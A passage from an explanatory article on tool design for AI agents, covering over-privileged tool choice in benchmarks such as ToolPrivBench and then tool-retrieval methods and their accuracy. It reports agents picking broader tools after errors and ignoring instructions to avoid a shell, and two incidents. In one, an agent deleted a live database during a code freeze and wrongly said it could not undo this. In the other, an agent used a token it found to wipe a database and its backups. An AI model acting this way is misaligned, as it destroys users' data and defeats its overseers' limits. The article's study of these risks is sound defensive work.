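This matters more because an agent with both tools may not always use `refund_order` for refunds and keep `run_sql` for questions about sales. In another of Goel's tests, the agent needed only its tools for reading and writing files, but it also had a shell and used it in four of ten runs. A stricter list of allowed tools stopped this, while the number of successful runs fell from seven to six.

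*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tendency on a larger scale with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools. Three of the tools are narrow, and the other three use more authority than the task needs, for example by skipping an approval step or changing every user's record instead of one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed one of the broader three.

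The agent gets up to five turns. The narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The benchmark counts a scenario against the agent if it uses a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

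Most of the better models' lapses came after an error. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. For the shop, the risk is probably greatest when `refund_order` times out and `run_sql` is still available. A refusal from the gate might have the same effect, which would be worse because the agent would be bypassing a limit, not just an outage. The benchmark doesn't test this, because none of its errors were related to permissions.

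Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to reduce its use of broad tools. Yang and colleagues applied such training to two small models, and both became far less willing to carry out harmful tasks. But one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, went from using broad tools in 50.4% of scenarios to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at broad tool use worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change on general tests.

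Most of the broad tools in this benchmark are named operations, such as `admin_force_hierarchy_change`, rather than interpreters, and a gate could leave them off its list. One runs a direct SQL update that bypasses the usual validation, much as `run_sql` would, but it can change only one field. The results therefore show how readily models choose tools with more authority, but not how often a model would write its own query to replace a narrow tool.

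### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

Models may choose broad tools because they aren't told which tools are broad. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by running eight models on all 544 scenarios (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). In one condition, they added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10". In a second, they instead instructed the model to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors. A third combined the labels and the instruction. As a control, they added similar labels that gave only a typical response time.

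In this test, each narrow tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. An agent that simply tried again could always finish the job without a broad tool. The table compares the models without any help and with both labels and instruction:

| Model | Broad tool before trying all narrow ones | Broad tool at any point | Finished without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% → 16.2% | 70.4% → 63.4% | 6.4% → 12.7% |
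| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Yang and colleagues used the measure in the first column of percentages, which makes the models look much more careful than they were. Without help, Kimi K2.5 used a broad tool too early in 18% of scenarios, but it eventually used one in 87%. It typically tried each narrow tool once and then stopped using them. For a shop worried about unlimited refunds, the 87% matters more, because a bad query does the same damage on the fourth attempt as on the first.

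Labels alone mostly delayed the use of broad tools. They cut Qwen3.5-397B's early use of broad tools from 38.4% to 19.1%, the largest percentage-point drop that labels alone produced for any model. But the share of scenarios it finished without a broad tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, it tried one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three narrow tools before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool, which worked.

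The content of the labels mattered, because the response-time labels didn't reduce early use of broad tools for any model, and increased it by 12 points for DeepSeek-v3.2. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks without a broad tool when given the instruction alone than when given the instruction combined with labels.

Claude's completion rates were low because in most scenarios it tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The study counts this as a failure, but many shops would be happy with an agent that tells them the refund system is down.

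These figures come from scenarios in which every narrow tool fails at first, so they overstate how often a model would use a broad tool in normal use. When Parkinson and colleagues turned off the errors for the three smallest models, the two from the Qwen family used a broad tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. The rates also depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues report 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on the benchmark's measure, while Parkinson and colleagues report 12.9%.

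A label would be less informative on an interpreter tool such as `run_sql`. One query can read a single order and another can delete every customer, so a fixed label can only describe the worst case. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement but warn against relying on them alone. With both forms of help, GPT-5.2 still used a broad tool in 13 of 544 scenarios, and a gate would have to stop those calls some other way.

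### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose service builds software for users, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Fortune). The user, Jason Lemkin, posted screenshots of what the agent wrote afterwards. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the German technology news site heise, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. That is a shell command, so the agent apparently had a general tool for running commands. Lemkin had also given it a file of instructions that ruled out changes without explicit permission, but nothing enforced them.

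The agent's account is the main evidence for what it did, and that account wasn't reliable on every point. The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that covers databases. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, according to a report archived by the AI Incident Database.

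A case from April 2026 shows why limiting the login a developer gives an agent isn't enough. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent's credentials failed during a routine task in a test environment. The agent then searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that this single command destroyed the live database and its backups. Particle News' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* adds that Railway asked for no confirmation and later restored the data from copies stored elsewhere.

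Much of this comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and the reports don't list the agent's tools. But hardly anyone would write a narrow tool that uses a token from an unrelated file, so the agent almost certainly sent the request through a general tool. Programs run through an interpreter tool can use any key they can find, including some the developer may not know about.

### OWASP's advice

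OWASP, which calls tools "extensions", recommends avoiding "open-ended extensions where possible", such as those that run a shell command or fetch any web address. If an agent needs to save its output to a file, a developer could give it a shell, but the agent could then run any other command too. OWASP advises building a tool that only writes files. Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, likewise recommends a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that can execute any shell command.

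This is expert judgement, and OWASP doesn't measure how much safer the narrow tools are. The experts seem to be getting more worried. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The words "where possible" allow for agents that can't work without an open-ended tool. A coding agent has to run tests and build software, and nobody can write a separate tool for every command involved. For such agents, OWASP's advice on permissions matters more than its advice on narrow tools. The shop's support agent is an easier case. Its narrow tools already cover refunds, and the manager's questions about sales need only a `run_sql` tool with a read-only login to a copy of the sales data that leaves out customers' names and addresses.

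## How does retrieval-based tool selection work?

A developer who keeps the narrow tools can still shorten the model's list through *tool retrieval*, which searches the catalogue and places only the best-matching definitions in the model's context. The gate checks calls as before. Retrieval removes errors caused by a long list but adds another kind, because the model can't call a tool that the search didn't find.

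### From a request to a short list

Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, built a typical system for 121 tools from five MCP servers. It works in five steps:

1. The software combines each tool's name, description and parameters into one text and stores it in a searchable index. This happens before any user arrives.
2. When a request comes in, the software forms a query. In this system, the query is simply the user's message.
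3. It scores every tool in the index against the query.
4. It returns the *k* tools with the highest scores, where *k* is a number the developer chooses.
5. The model receives those *k* definitions, chooses a tool and fills in its arguments.

The fifth step is the same as with full context, except that the list is shorter. In the researchers' tests, steps two to four took less than a tenth of a second, far less than a language model needs to reply.

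### Patterns, keywords and embeddings

The software can score tools in several ways. The crudest is *pattern matching*, which finds every tool whose text fits a template. In Anthropic's example, the pattern `get_.*_data` matches both `get_user_data` and `get_weather_data`. This works well if whoever writes the pattern can guess the names the tool's author chose.

*Keyword ranking* counts the words that a query and a tool's text have in common. The standard formula is BM25, which adds up a score for each word *w* in the query:

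score = Σ idf(*w*) × *f* × (*c* + 1) / (*f* + *c* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L* / *L*_avg))

*f* is how often the word occurs in the tool's text, *L* is the length of that text and *L*_avg is the average length. idf(*w*) is larger for words that appear in few tools' texts, so "refund" counts for more than "the". The constants *c* and *b* are often set to about 1.5 and 0.75. With those values, a word that occurs twice in a text of average length scores only 1.43 times as much as a word that occurs once, so an author gains little by repeating it.

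Keyword ranking can't connect "reimburse" with "refund", because they are different words. *Embeddings* can. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the query's vector **q** with each tool's vector **t** by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**q**, **t**) = (**q** · **t**) / (|**q**| × |**t**|)

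Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "My mug arrived broken and I want my money back." The catalogue has the shop's three tools and a courier's tool for reporting damage. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, but this example uses just three, for payment, damage and delivery. The message gets the vector (2, 3, 1).

| Tool | Description | Vector | Cosine |
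|---|---|---|---|
| `report_damage` | Report an item that arrived broken to the courier. | (0, 3, 2) | 0.82 |
| `refund_order` | Pay back part or all of the price of an order. | (3, 1, 0) | 0.76 |
| `get_order` | Fetch the record of an order. | (1, 0, 2) | 0.48 |
| `update_address` | Change the address to which an order ships. | (0, 0, 3) | 0.27 |

For the first tool, the cosine is (2×0 + 3×3 + 1×2) / (√14 × √13) = 11 / 13.5 = 0.82. The customer wants a refund, but the wrong tool ranks first because most of the message is about the damage. BM25 would also rank `report_damage` first, since the message shares "arrived" and "broken" with it but only "back" with `refund_order`.

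Real searches go wrong in similar ways. In *Dynamic ReAct*, Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues (2025) searched a large catalogue for "send email" and got mostly unrelated tools from Braze, a marketing service. Gmail's send tool ranked sixth, and Outlook's wasn't in the top ten. All three tools they wanted reached the top five after they switched to another embedding model and had a language model add likely uses to each tool's description. Combining embeddings with BM25 put more of the right tools in the top ten but fewer in the top five, because keyword matches promoted tools such as a Google Maps search when the query called for a general web search.

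Good descriptions therefore matter even more with retrieval. Anthropic contrasts `search_customer_orders`, whose description mentions date range, status and total amount, with `query_db_orders`, described as "Execute order query". A model given every tool definition might still work out what the second tool is for, but a model that relies on retrieval may never see it.

### Recall at k

*Recall at k* is the share of needed tools that appear among the *k* tools returned. To refund the mug, the agent needs `get_order` to find the price and `refund_order` to return the money. In the ranking above, recall is 0 at *k* = 1, one half at *k* = 2 and 1 at *k* = 3.

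Papers also report the *hit rate*, the share of requests for which the search returns at least one relevant tool. It can look much better than recall. Mudunuri and colleagues report these averages over 140 requests:

| *k* | Hit rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 90.6% |

When the search returned three tools, almost every request got at least one relevant tool, but on average the search missed 40% of the relevant tools. Some of the missed tools may have been alternatives that the agent didn't need. The paper's figures also contain an error, because the precision it gives at *k* = 1, 92.1%, differs from the hit rate. With a single result, both measure how often that result is relevant.

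Recall can overstate how well a search serves a task that needs several tools. If the search returns three of the four tools an agent needs, recall is 75%, but the agent usually can't finish the task. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, therefore also measures *completeness at k*, the share of requests for which the search returns every needed tool.

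A developer can raise recall by increasing *k*, but this gradually brings back the long tool list that retrieval was meant to shorten. The alternative is to improve the query, and the main designs differ in who writes it and when.

### One search on the user's request

The simplest design searches once, with the user's own words, before the model starts work. *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) does this for whole MCP servers. It compares the user's task with an index of server descriptions and picks the closest matches. It can then test each candidate by generating an example query and checking the response. Only the best server's description goes into the prompt. The test is harmless on the web-search servers Gan and Sun used, but on a server that issues refunds, a developer would need to make sure the test couldn't issue a real one.

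Searching for tools with the user's own words shortens the list without extra requests to the main model, and it works with models that weren't trained to search for tools. But those words may have little in common with the tools' descriptions, and they may not mention every step. When Gaurav and colleagues searched for tools to monitor Twitter mentions and put them into a Google Sheets list, the top results were all for Twitter. A system that selects only one server also misses needed tools whenever a task requires two servers.

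The mismatch gets worse with realistic office work. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of backing up a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent may first have to assign itself a role with the right permissions, but people asking for a backup don't mention roles. When the researchers used the task descriptions as queries, the top 20 results contained only 16.2% of the needed tools. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own queries during the task, it found 44.9%, although it retrieved fewer than 14 tools on average.

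### Searches the model makes as it works

The second design gives the model search as a tool, so the model writes its own query. If the shop's agent reads the message about the mug and searches for "refund an order", the query is almost entirely about payment. Its vector is (3, 0, 0), and `refund_order` now scores 0.95, `get_order` 0.45 and `report_damage` zero.

Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, have the model write a short structured request whenever it needs a tool:

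```
server: online shop, customer orders
tool: refund an order
```

In one example, a user asks for help with a bug in a file. The model first requests a tool to read the file, then one to edit it, and then one to run the corrected code. A single search based on the user's original message would have had to return all three tools. If the results don't fit, the model can rephrase the request and search again.

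Gaurav and colleagues add a step in which the model chooses which search results to load. The model can send several queries at once, and the software collects 20 candidates for each, removes duplicates and keeps at most five per application. The model then reads this list and usually loads fewer than five tools. A broad search can then include the right tool without filling the context with full definitions. This method requires at least two extra calls, one to search and one to load.

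The model also has to know when searching is worthwhile. Gaurav and colleagues saw agents search in vain for special tools to do generic jobs, such as making a table. The researchers fixed this by giving the agents a few default tools. Telling the model what's available can also help, and Anthropic recommends that the instructions list the kinds of tools it can search for. But when Gaurav and colleagues listed application names, the agent began to load tools it didn't need. When a user asked for a table comparing software products, it loaded tools for Airtable and Coda, which the user hadn't mentioned. Listing broad categories may be a reasonable compromise.

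### Servers first, then tools

A *hierarchical* search finds the right server or category before it looks for a tool. This helps when different servers have similar tools. In *MCP-Zero*, the software first compares the model's `server` line with descriptions of the servers and keeps the closest ones. It then compares the `tool` line with the tools on those servers, and ranks them by

score = (*s*_server × *s*_tool) × max(*s*_server, *s*_tool)

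where *s*_server and *s*_tool are the two cosine similarities.

Suppose the agent wants to change the address on one of the shop's orders. The description of the courier's `update_address` matches the request more closely, so its tool similarity is 0.7 and the shop's is 0.6. But the request names the shop, so the server similarity is 0.8 for the shop and 0.4 for the courier. The shop's tool scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.38 and the courier's scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.20. A search on tool descriptions alone would have ranked the courier's tool first.

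The drawback is that if the software wrongly discards the shop's server in the first stage, the shop's tools can't appear in that search's results, however well they match. Server descriptions are often a single sentence, so Fei and colleagues also write a longer summary for each server, with examples of its use, and count whichever of the two matches better.

The extra stage may not always be worth it. Gaurav and colleagues found that a separate search for applications added a call without improving accuracy much, since the model could name an application such as Gmail in its query. AnyTool goes further and has language-model agents explore the hierarchy themselves. When Zhang ran it, it found complete sets of tools far more often than most other methods, but it took a median of more than 30 model calls and about five minutes per request, which is too long for a customer waiting in a chat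 window.

### Tool search from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic offers a ready-made version of the second design, so developers no longer have to build all of it themselves. The developer sends every definition to Anthropic but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the model's context. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, at least one tool must not be deferred, normally the search tool itself. When Claude needs another tool, it writes either a pattern or a BM25 query. Anthropic returns references to up to five matching tools by default, then expands them into full definitions for Claude to choose from.

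Neither of the two built-in searches uses embeddings, though developers can supply their own search that does. The lack of embeddings matters less than it would if the search used the user's own words, because Claude writes the query. It can guess that a tool for giving money back probably has "refund" in its name, or write a pattern that covers several synonyms.

Anthropic illustrates the savings with a catalogue of more than 50 tools. Loading every definition takes about 72,000 tokens and brings the context to about 77,000 before any work begins. With tool search, the search tool takes about 500 tokens and the three to five tools it finds take about 3,000. The total context falls to about 8,700 tokens, a reduction of 89% (Anthropic gives 85%). The discount for cached input still applies, because the deferred definitions aren't part of the start of the prompt. Anthropic advises developers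 to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded. For the shop, these would include `get_order` and `refund_order`, while the Slack tools could wait for a search. The catalogue can hold up to 10,000 tools.

OpenAI's tool search is closer to the hierarchical design. Developers group functions into *namespaces*, and the model initially receives only each namespace's name and description. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a customer's open orders. The model requests the `crm` namespace, receives the definition of `list_open_orders` and calls it. Because the model picks a namespace rather than writing a search query, a vague namespace description can hide every function inside.

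Deferring functions one by one saves much less with OpenAI's system, because it defers only the argument schema and still shows the model each function's name and description. The company with 200 narrow tools would therefore do better to group them. OpenAI also says its models have mainly learned to search groups.

Developers can also run the search in their own software, for example to offer different tools to different customers. Their software may return tools that weren't in the original request, and OpenAI warns developers to validate these tools' schemas and expose only definitions they trust.

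### TheMCPCompany's gateway

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested retrieval on a much larger catalogue in *TheMCPCompany*, which simulates a software company whose services offer 18,505 tools, almost 17,000 of them for Azure. No model they tested could hold all the definitions in context. Their agent connects to a *gateway*, a single MCP server that sits between the agent and all the other servers and has only two tools of its own.

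A tool finder embeds the model's query, compares it with an embedding of each tool's full specification and returns the closest specifications. A dispatcher then calls the tools that the model has found.

Suppose the agent has to send someone a message. It searches for a messaging tool, reads in the specification that the tool requires a username, and then searches for another tool that finds a username from a person's name. A single search on the user's request could easily miss this prerequisite. GPT-5 often worked out the prerequisite from the messaging tool's arguments, while GPT-4.1 tended to call the tool first and search again only after an error. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also gave their agent a command line, and on the Azure tasks GPT-4.1 and o3 often used it instead of searching, despite clear instructions.

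Arcade.dev, which sells this kind of software, runs a similar gateway for customers. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway offers about 8,200 tools through three fixed ones. The gateway makes each call with the user's own credentials and checks that the user has agreed to the call.

A gateway works with any agent that supports MCP, and its short list of tools never changes, which suits caching. But the model has to write the real tool call inside the arguments of another call. Gaurav and colleagues built a similar design and found that models got worse at using it as conversations grew longer, because they are better at calling tools directly. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by turning search results into ordinary tools.

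### When retrieval pays

Retrieval helps only if the accuracy gained from a shorter list outweighs the tools that the search misses. Let *r* be the chance that the search finds a needed tool. Let *a*_short be the chance that the model then makes the right call from the short list, and *a*_full the same chance with the full list. If a task needs *n* different tools, the chances of success are:

- with retrieval: (*r* × *a*_short)ⁿ
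- with full context: (*a*_full)ⁿ

Retrieval improves tool-selection accuracy when *r* × *a*_short is greater than *a*_full, or equivalently when *r* is greater than *a*_full / *a*_short. The number of tools cancels out of this condition.

Suppose recall is 0.95, and the model gets 97% of calls right with the short list and 88% with the full one. A task that needs four tools succeeds (0.95 × 0.97)⁴ = 72% of the time with retrieval and 0.88⁴ = 60% without. Retrieval would break even at a recall of 0.88 / 0.97 = 0.91. A stronger model that gets 95% of calls right with the full list would need a recall of 0.98 to break even. If accuracy is the only concern, a model that handles long lists well therefore needs a more accurate search to benefit from retrieval. A developer may still want retrieval to save tokens, and a catalogue like TheMCPCompany's requires it.

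This calculation treats all four tools as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that one of them is an unstated prerequisite, such as looking up the ID of a customer who gave only a name, and that the search finds it just 60% of the time. The chance of success with retrieval falls to

(0.95 × 0.97)³ × (0.60 × 0.97) = 46%

which is well below the 60% for full context. To break even, the search would have to find the prerequisite 79% of the time. A second attempt could be enough. If it also had a 60% chance, independent of the first, the model would find the tool 84% of the time and finish 64% of its tasks. In practice, a second query that resembles the first will often miss the same tool.

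Like the earlier formula for tasks with several calls, these formulas assume independence. They also assume that finding one tool is independent of finding another, which is often untrue. If the four tools are in one namespace, the model will probably find all of them or none. In the extreme case, it finds all four 95% of the time and none otherwise, and success with retrieval rises from 72% to 0.95 × 0.97⁴ = 84%. A developer should therefore measure completeness on real tasks instead of multiplying average recalls.

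The formulas also assume that a task fails if the agent lacks a tool it needs. Zhang's results suggest that this is nearly true when the agent can't search again. He gave an agent 16 tools for each of 60 tasks in simulated everyday apps. It completed all 21 tasks for which the 16 included everything it needed, but only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, but the same agent completed 26 of them when it had exactly the right tools.

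## How much accuracy does retrieval recover?

Retrieval can raise or lower accuracy a lot, even for the same model. When it had to search for its tools, Claude Opus 4 gained 25 points in Anthropic's tests but lost 16 in ComplexMCP, Li and colleagues' benchmark of 47 long tasks. Retrieval seems to help when the full list of tool definitions is long enough to cause errors and the request makes clear which tools it needs. It probably does worst on tasks that depend on tools the request never mentions.

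### Anthropic's internal tests

Anthropic ran what it calls "MCP evaluations" on large tool libraries, with and without its tool search. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Without tool search | With tool search | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49% | 74% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 42% |

Tool search removed a similar share of each model's errors. The newer model gained only a third as many points as the older one, mainly because it made fewer errors before tool search was added.

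If every task required tools that the search had to find, the search found them in at least 88% of Opus 4.5's tasks. Most systems that other researchers have tested find complete sets of tools far less often. This may be because Anthropic's tasks needed only one or two tools each, or because Claude searched again when the first results didn't fit.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from its post how much accuracy retrieval recovers, because the company published neither the tasks nor their number. It also didn't give the size of the catalogue or define "accuracy", which could mean completed tasks or correct calls. If there were 50 tasks, Opus 4.5's gain would be about four tasks. The figures are a good reason for developers to test tool search on their own catalogues, but they can't be used to forecast the results.

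### RAG-MCP's threefold gain

An often-quoted result comes from RAG-MCP, Gan and Sun's system, which searches for a single MCP server before the model starts work. Red Hat's *Tool RAG* (2025) credits the system to Anthropic, although Gan and Sun list universities in Beijing and London as their affiliations. Red Hat also describes a gain from 13% to 43% "in a large toolset", which Gan and Sun's paper doesn't support.

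Gan and Sun used the model qwen-max-0125 and web-search tasks from a benchmark called MCPBench. They measured how often the model selected the correct server:

| Method | Correct server | Average prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions in the prompt | 13.62% | 2,134 |
| Keyword filter, then the model chooses | 18.20% | 1,646 |
| RAG-MCP | 43.13% | 1,084 |

The paper doesn't give the number of servers in the first row, but 2,134 tokens is a short prompt. It would hold about two definitions from Anthropic's five-server inventory, or 22 from ComplexMCP. In the IBM study of long tool lists, GPT-4o got about three quarters of its calls right with 741 tools. So the length of the list probably doesn't explain why qwen-max chose wrongly six times out of seven. The servers may have had very similar descriptions, since all the tasks were web searches.

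The 43.13% accuracy mainly measures the search, because RAG-MCP gives the model only the top-ranked server. If the model always used that server, the search ranked the wrong one first in more than half of the trials.

Gan and Sun report 20 trials per method, but their accuracies are not all multiples of 5%, so the percentages must come from a larger count. They also name DeepSeek-V3 as the judge of the answers in one place and a Llama model in another.

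Gan and Sun's second experiment varied the number of servers from 1 to 11,100. The success rate was above 90% for positions below 30, and most attempts failed beyond about 100. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* cites this as clear evidence that accuracy falls as the list grows. But Gan and Sun drew the servers from a registry of about 4,400, too few to fill the longest lists without repeats. They also say the model read every definition but attribute the failures to imprecise retrieval, so it is hard to tell whether the model or the search failed.

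### Large losses in ComplexMCP

Li and colleagues gave two models the same tasks with all 315 definitions in context and with three kinds of retrieval. In two of these, the software searched once with the user's request and returned 30 or 60 tools. In the third, the model started with only a search tool and wrote its own queries as it worked. The results are averages over three runs:

| Arrangement | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Claude Opus 4, success | Gemini 3 Flash, completion | Claude Opus 4, completion |
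|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 55.31% | 41.84% | 85.79% | 75.48% |
| Model searches as it works | 36.88% | 25.52% | 70.89% | 54.40% |
| One search, 60 tools | 27.65% | 24.82% | 41.96% | 41.34% |
| One search, 30 tools | 13.47% | 11.34% | 22.23% | 21.74% |

Gemini completed about 26 tasks with the full list, 17 when it wrote its own queries and 6 with 30 retrieved tools. The drop to 17 is small enough that chance may account for part of it, though Claude's drop was almost as large. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop to 6.

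When Gemini searched as it worked, it still made 71% of the required changes, so it often completed most of a task. With 30 tools, it made only 22%.

Gemini also made more failed calls with retrieval. With the full list, it made 0.68 calls per task that had the right form but failed when the application ran them. With 30 retrieved tools, it made 6.45. It was probably calling tools without having the others they depend on, such as a tool for sending messages without one for looking up the recipient's ID. Its malformed calls rose from none to about one for every two tasks. These include calls to invented tools, which a gate would refuse.

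Missing tools didn't lead to a general rise in wrong changes. For every 100 entries that Gemini had to change, it wrongly changed about 4 others with the full list of tools, 3 with 30 retrieved tools and 6 when it searched for tools as it worked. Claude's figures were 7, 2 and 6. An agent that gets stuck early makes fewer changes of any kind, including wrong ones.

Searching cut Gemini's initial prompt from about 30,000 tokens to 334. The tool results it received, including search results, grew from 1,750 tokens to 4,322. This was still a large net saving in text, but task success fell by 18 points.

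### Possible reasons for the conflict

Differences in how well models handle long contexts can't fully explain the conflict, because both sets of tests include Claude Opus 4. But the ability to handle long contexts does help explain the losses in ComplexMCP. Li and colleagues found that adding distractor tools in that benchmark had little effect on Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Shortening the list could therefore prevent few errors, which left little gain to offset the harm when the search missed a needed tool. The distractors did hurt GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which might have gained more from retrieval, but the researchers tested it only with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

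Longer tool definitions may explain why the full list did more harm in Anthropic's tests. The 58 tools in Anthropic's inventory take up almost twice as much context as ComplexMCP's 315. If Anthropic tested its models on similarly long definitions, the full list may have caused more errors that search could then remove, but neither study tested this.

*The embedding model* is another possible cause. Li and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is small and fairly old. However, in a test reported in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, MiniLM ranked the right function among the top five for 97.5% of requests. It searched 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, a catalogue slightly larger than ComplexMCP's. Each request needed one function and more or less described it, as in the example of the triangle's area. So a small embedding model can search a catalogue of this size if the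 request resembles the tool's description.

Two other studies reran their agents with a different embedding model. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 95 everyday tasks with 527 tools from 70 MCP servers. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks with one embedding model and 76.84% with another, a difference of two tasks. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that better embeddings helped GPT-4.1 in their simulated software company but made no meaningful difference for GPT-5-mini. Neither study used MiniLM or ComplexMCP's tasks, so a stronger embedding model might still recover some of the loss on ComplexMCP.

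The two search systems also differ in how the model calls the tools it finds. Anthropic's system turns search results into ordinary tools. In ComplexMCP, the model read the tool definitions in a search result and wrote its calls as text, in a format described in its instructions. The researchers didn't test whether this affected accuracy.

Li and colleagues say the likely cause is that some tools depend on others, but they didn't test this. A model that can't see the whole catalogue may not realise that an intermediate step exists, so it never searches for it. Another study examined which tools different searches miss.

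### Finding every tool a request needs

Zhang compared several kinds of search on two catalogues. The first, AppWorld, is a simulation of everyday apps with 456 tools, and experts have labelled which tools supply inputs to others. Its 345 requests need a median of six tools each. The second has 257 tools from real MCP servers and 103 tasks from the MCP-Bench benchmark. The table shows recall and completeness when each search returns 16 tools.

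| Search method | AppWorld, recall | AppWorld, complete | MCP-Bench, recall | MCP-Bench, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 18.8% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 12.6% |
| Embeddings (better of two models) | 33.6% | 6.4% | 71.7% | 33.0% |
| Model splits the request, then embeddings | 41.7% | 3.5% | 77.6% | 35.9% |
| Server first, then tool (MCP-Zero) | 23.4% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 24.3% |
| Model explores a hierarchy (AnyTool) | 75.7% | 30.1% | 78.3% | 39.8% |
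| Trained on sets of tools (COLT) | 70.2% | 32.8% | 88.7% | 58.3% |

Even the best methods returned incomplete tool sets for two thirds of the AppWorld requests, and Zhang's agent almost always failed when its set was incomplete.

COLT learns from labelled requests which tools belong together. Zhang trained it on 75 to 90 requests for each catalogue, and it then searched without calling a language model. On AppWorld, it did about as well as the much slower AnyTool. A company with records of about a hundred completed tasks could try training COLT on them.

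COLT also tended to find related tools together. If it had found each of six tools independently with a probability of 0.702, it would have found all six about 12% of the time (0.702⁶), but it returned complete sets almost three times as often.

On AppWorld, AnyTool usually found the tool that the request named but missed the tools that supplied its inputs, which was the main cause of 162 of its 241 incomplete results. The simpler keyword and embedding searches mostly missed the named tool itself. If ComplexMCP is similar, dependencies between tools may explain much of the loss when the model wrote its own queries. The larger loss with a single search would then come more from differences in wording between the request and the tools' descriptions.

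COLT's errors look easier to fix. On AppWorld, 58% of the tools it missed were ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would have included them. In ComplexMCP, too, raising the number of retrieved tools from 30 to 60 roughly doubled both models' success rates.

Zhang also shows how an average can hide these failures. He ran five searches on the 7,961 requests in ToolRet, a standard benchmark for tool retrieval, and each search returned ten tools per request. The searches found the right tool for 58% to 67% of requests that needed one, but found the complete set for only 8% to 17% of requests that needed four or more. More than half of the benchmark's requests need a single tool, so the overall score is much higher than the score for requests that need four or more.

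The study doesn't compare retrieval with giving the model the full catalogue. AppWorld's catalogue takes about 65,000 tokens and MCP-Bench's about 59,000, and both would have fitted in the context window of the model Zhang used. A developer with a catalogue of this size and a model that handles long lists well should try the full list before building a retrieval system.

### What a perfect search would add

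When a catalogue is too large for the context, the useful comparison is between an agent that searches for tools and one that is given the right ones. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues compared the two on 175 office tasks in TheMCPCompany. The agent either searched the catalogue of more than 18,000 tools or received a small hand-picked set that was enough for the task. A third version used a web browser, a general-purpose tool. The table gives the share of tasks completed, and the last column shows how many of the hand-picked tools the agent's own searches found.

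| Model | Browser | Searched tools | Hand-picked tools | Recall of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% | 58.7% |
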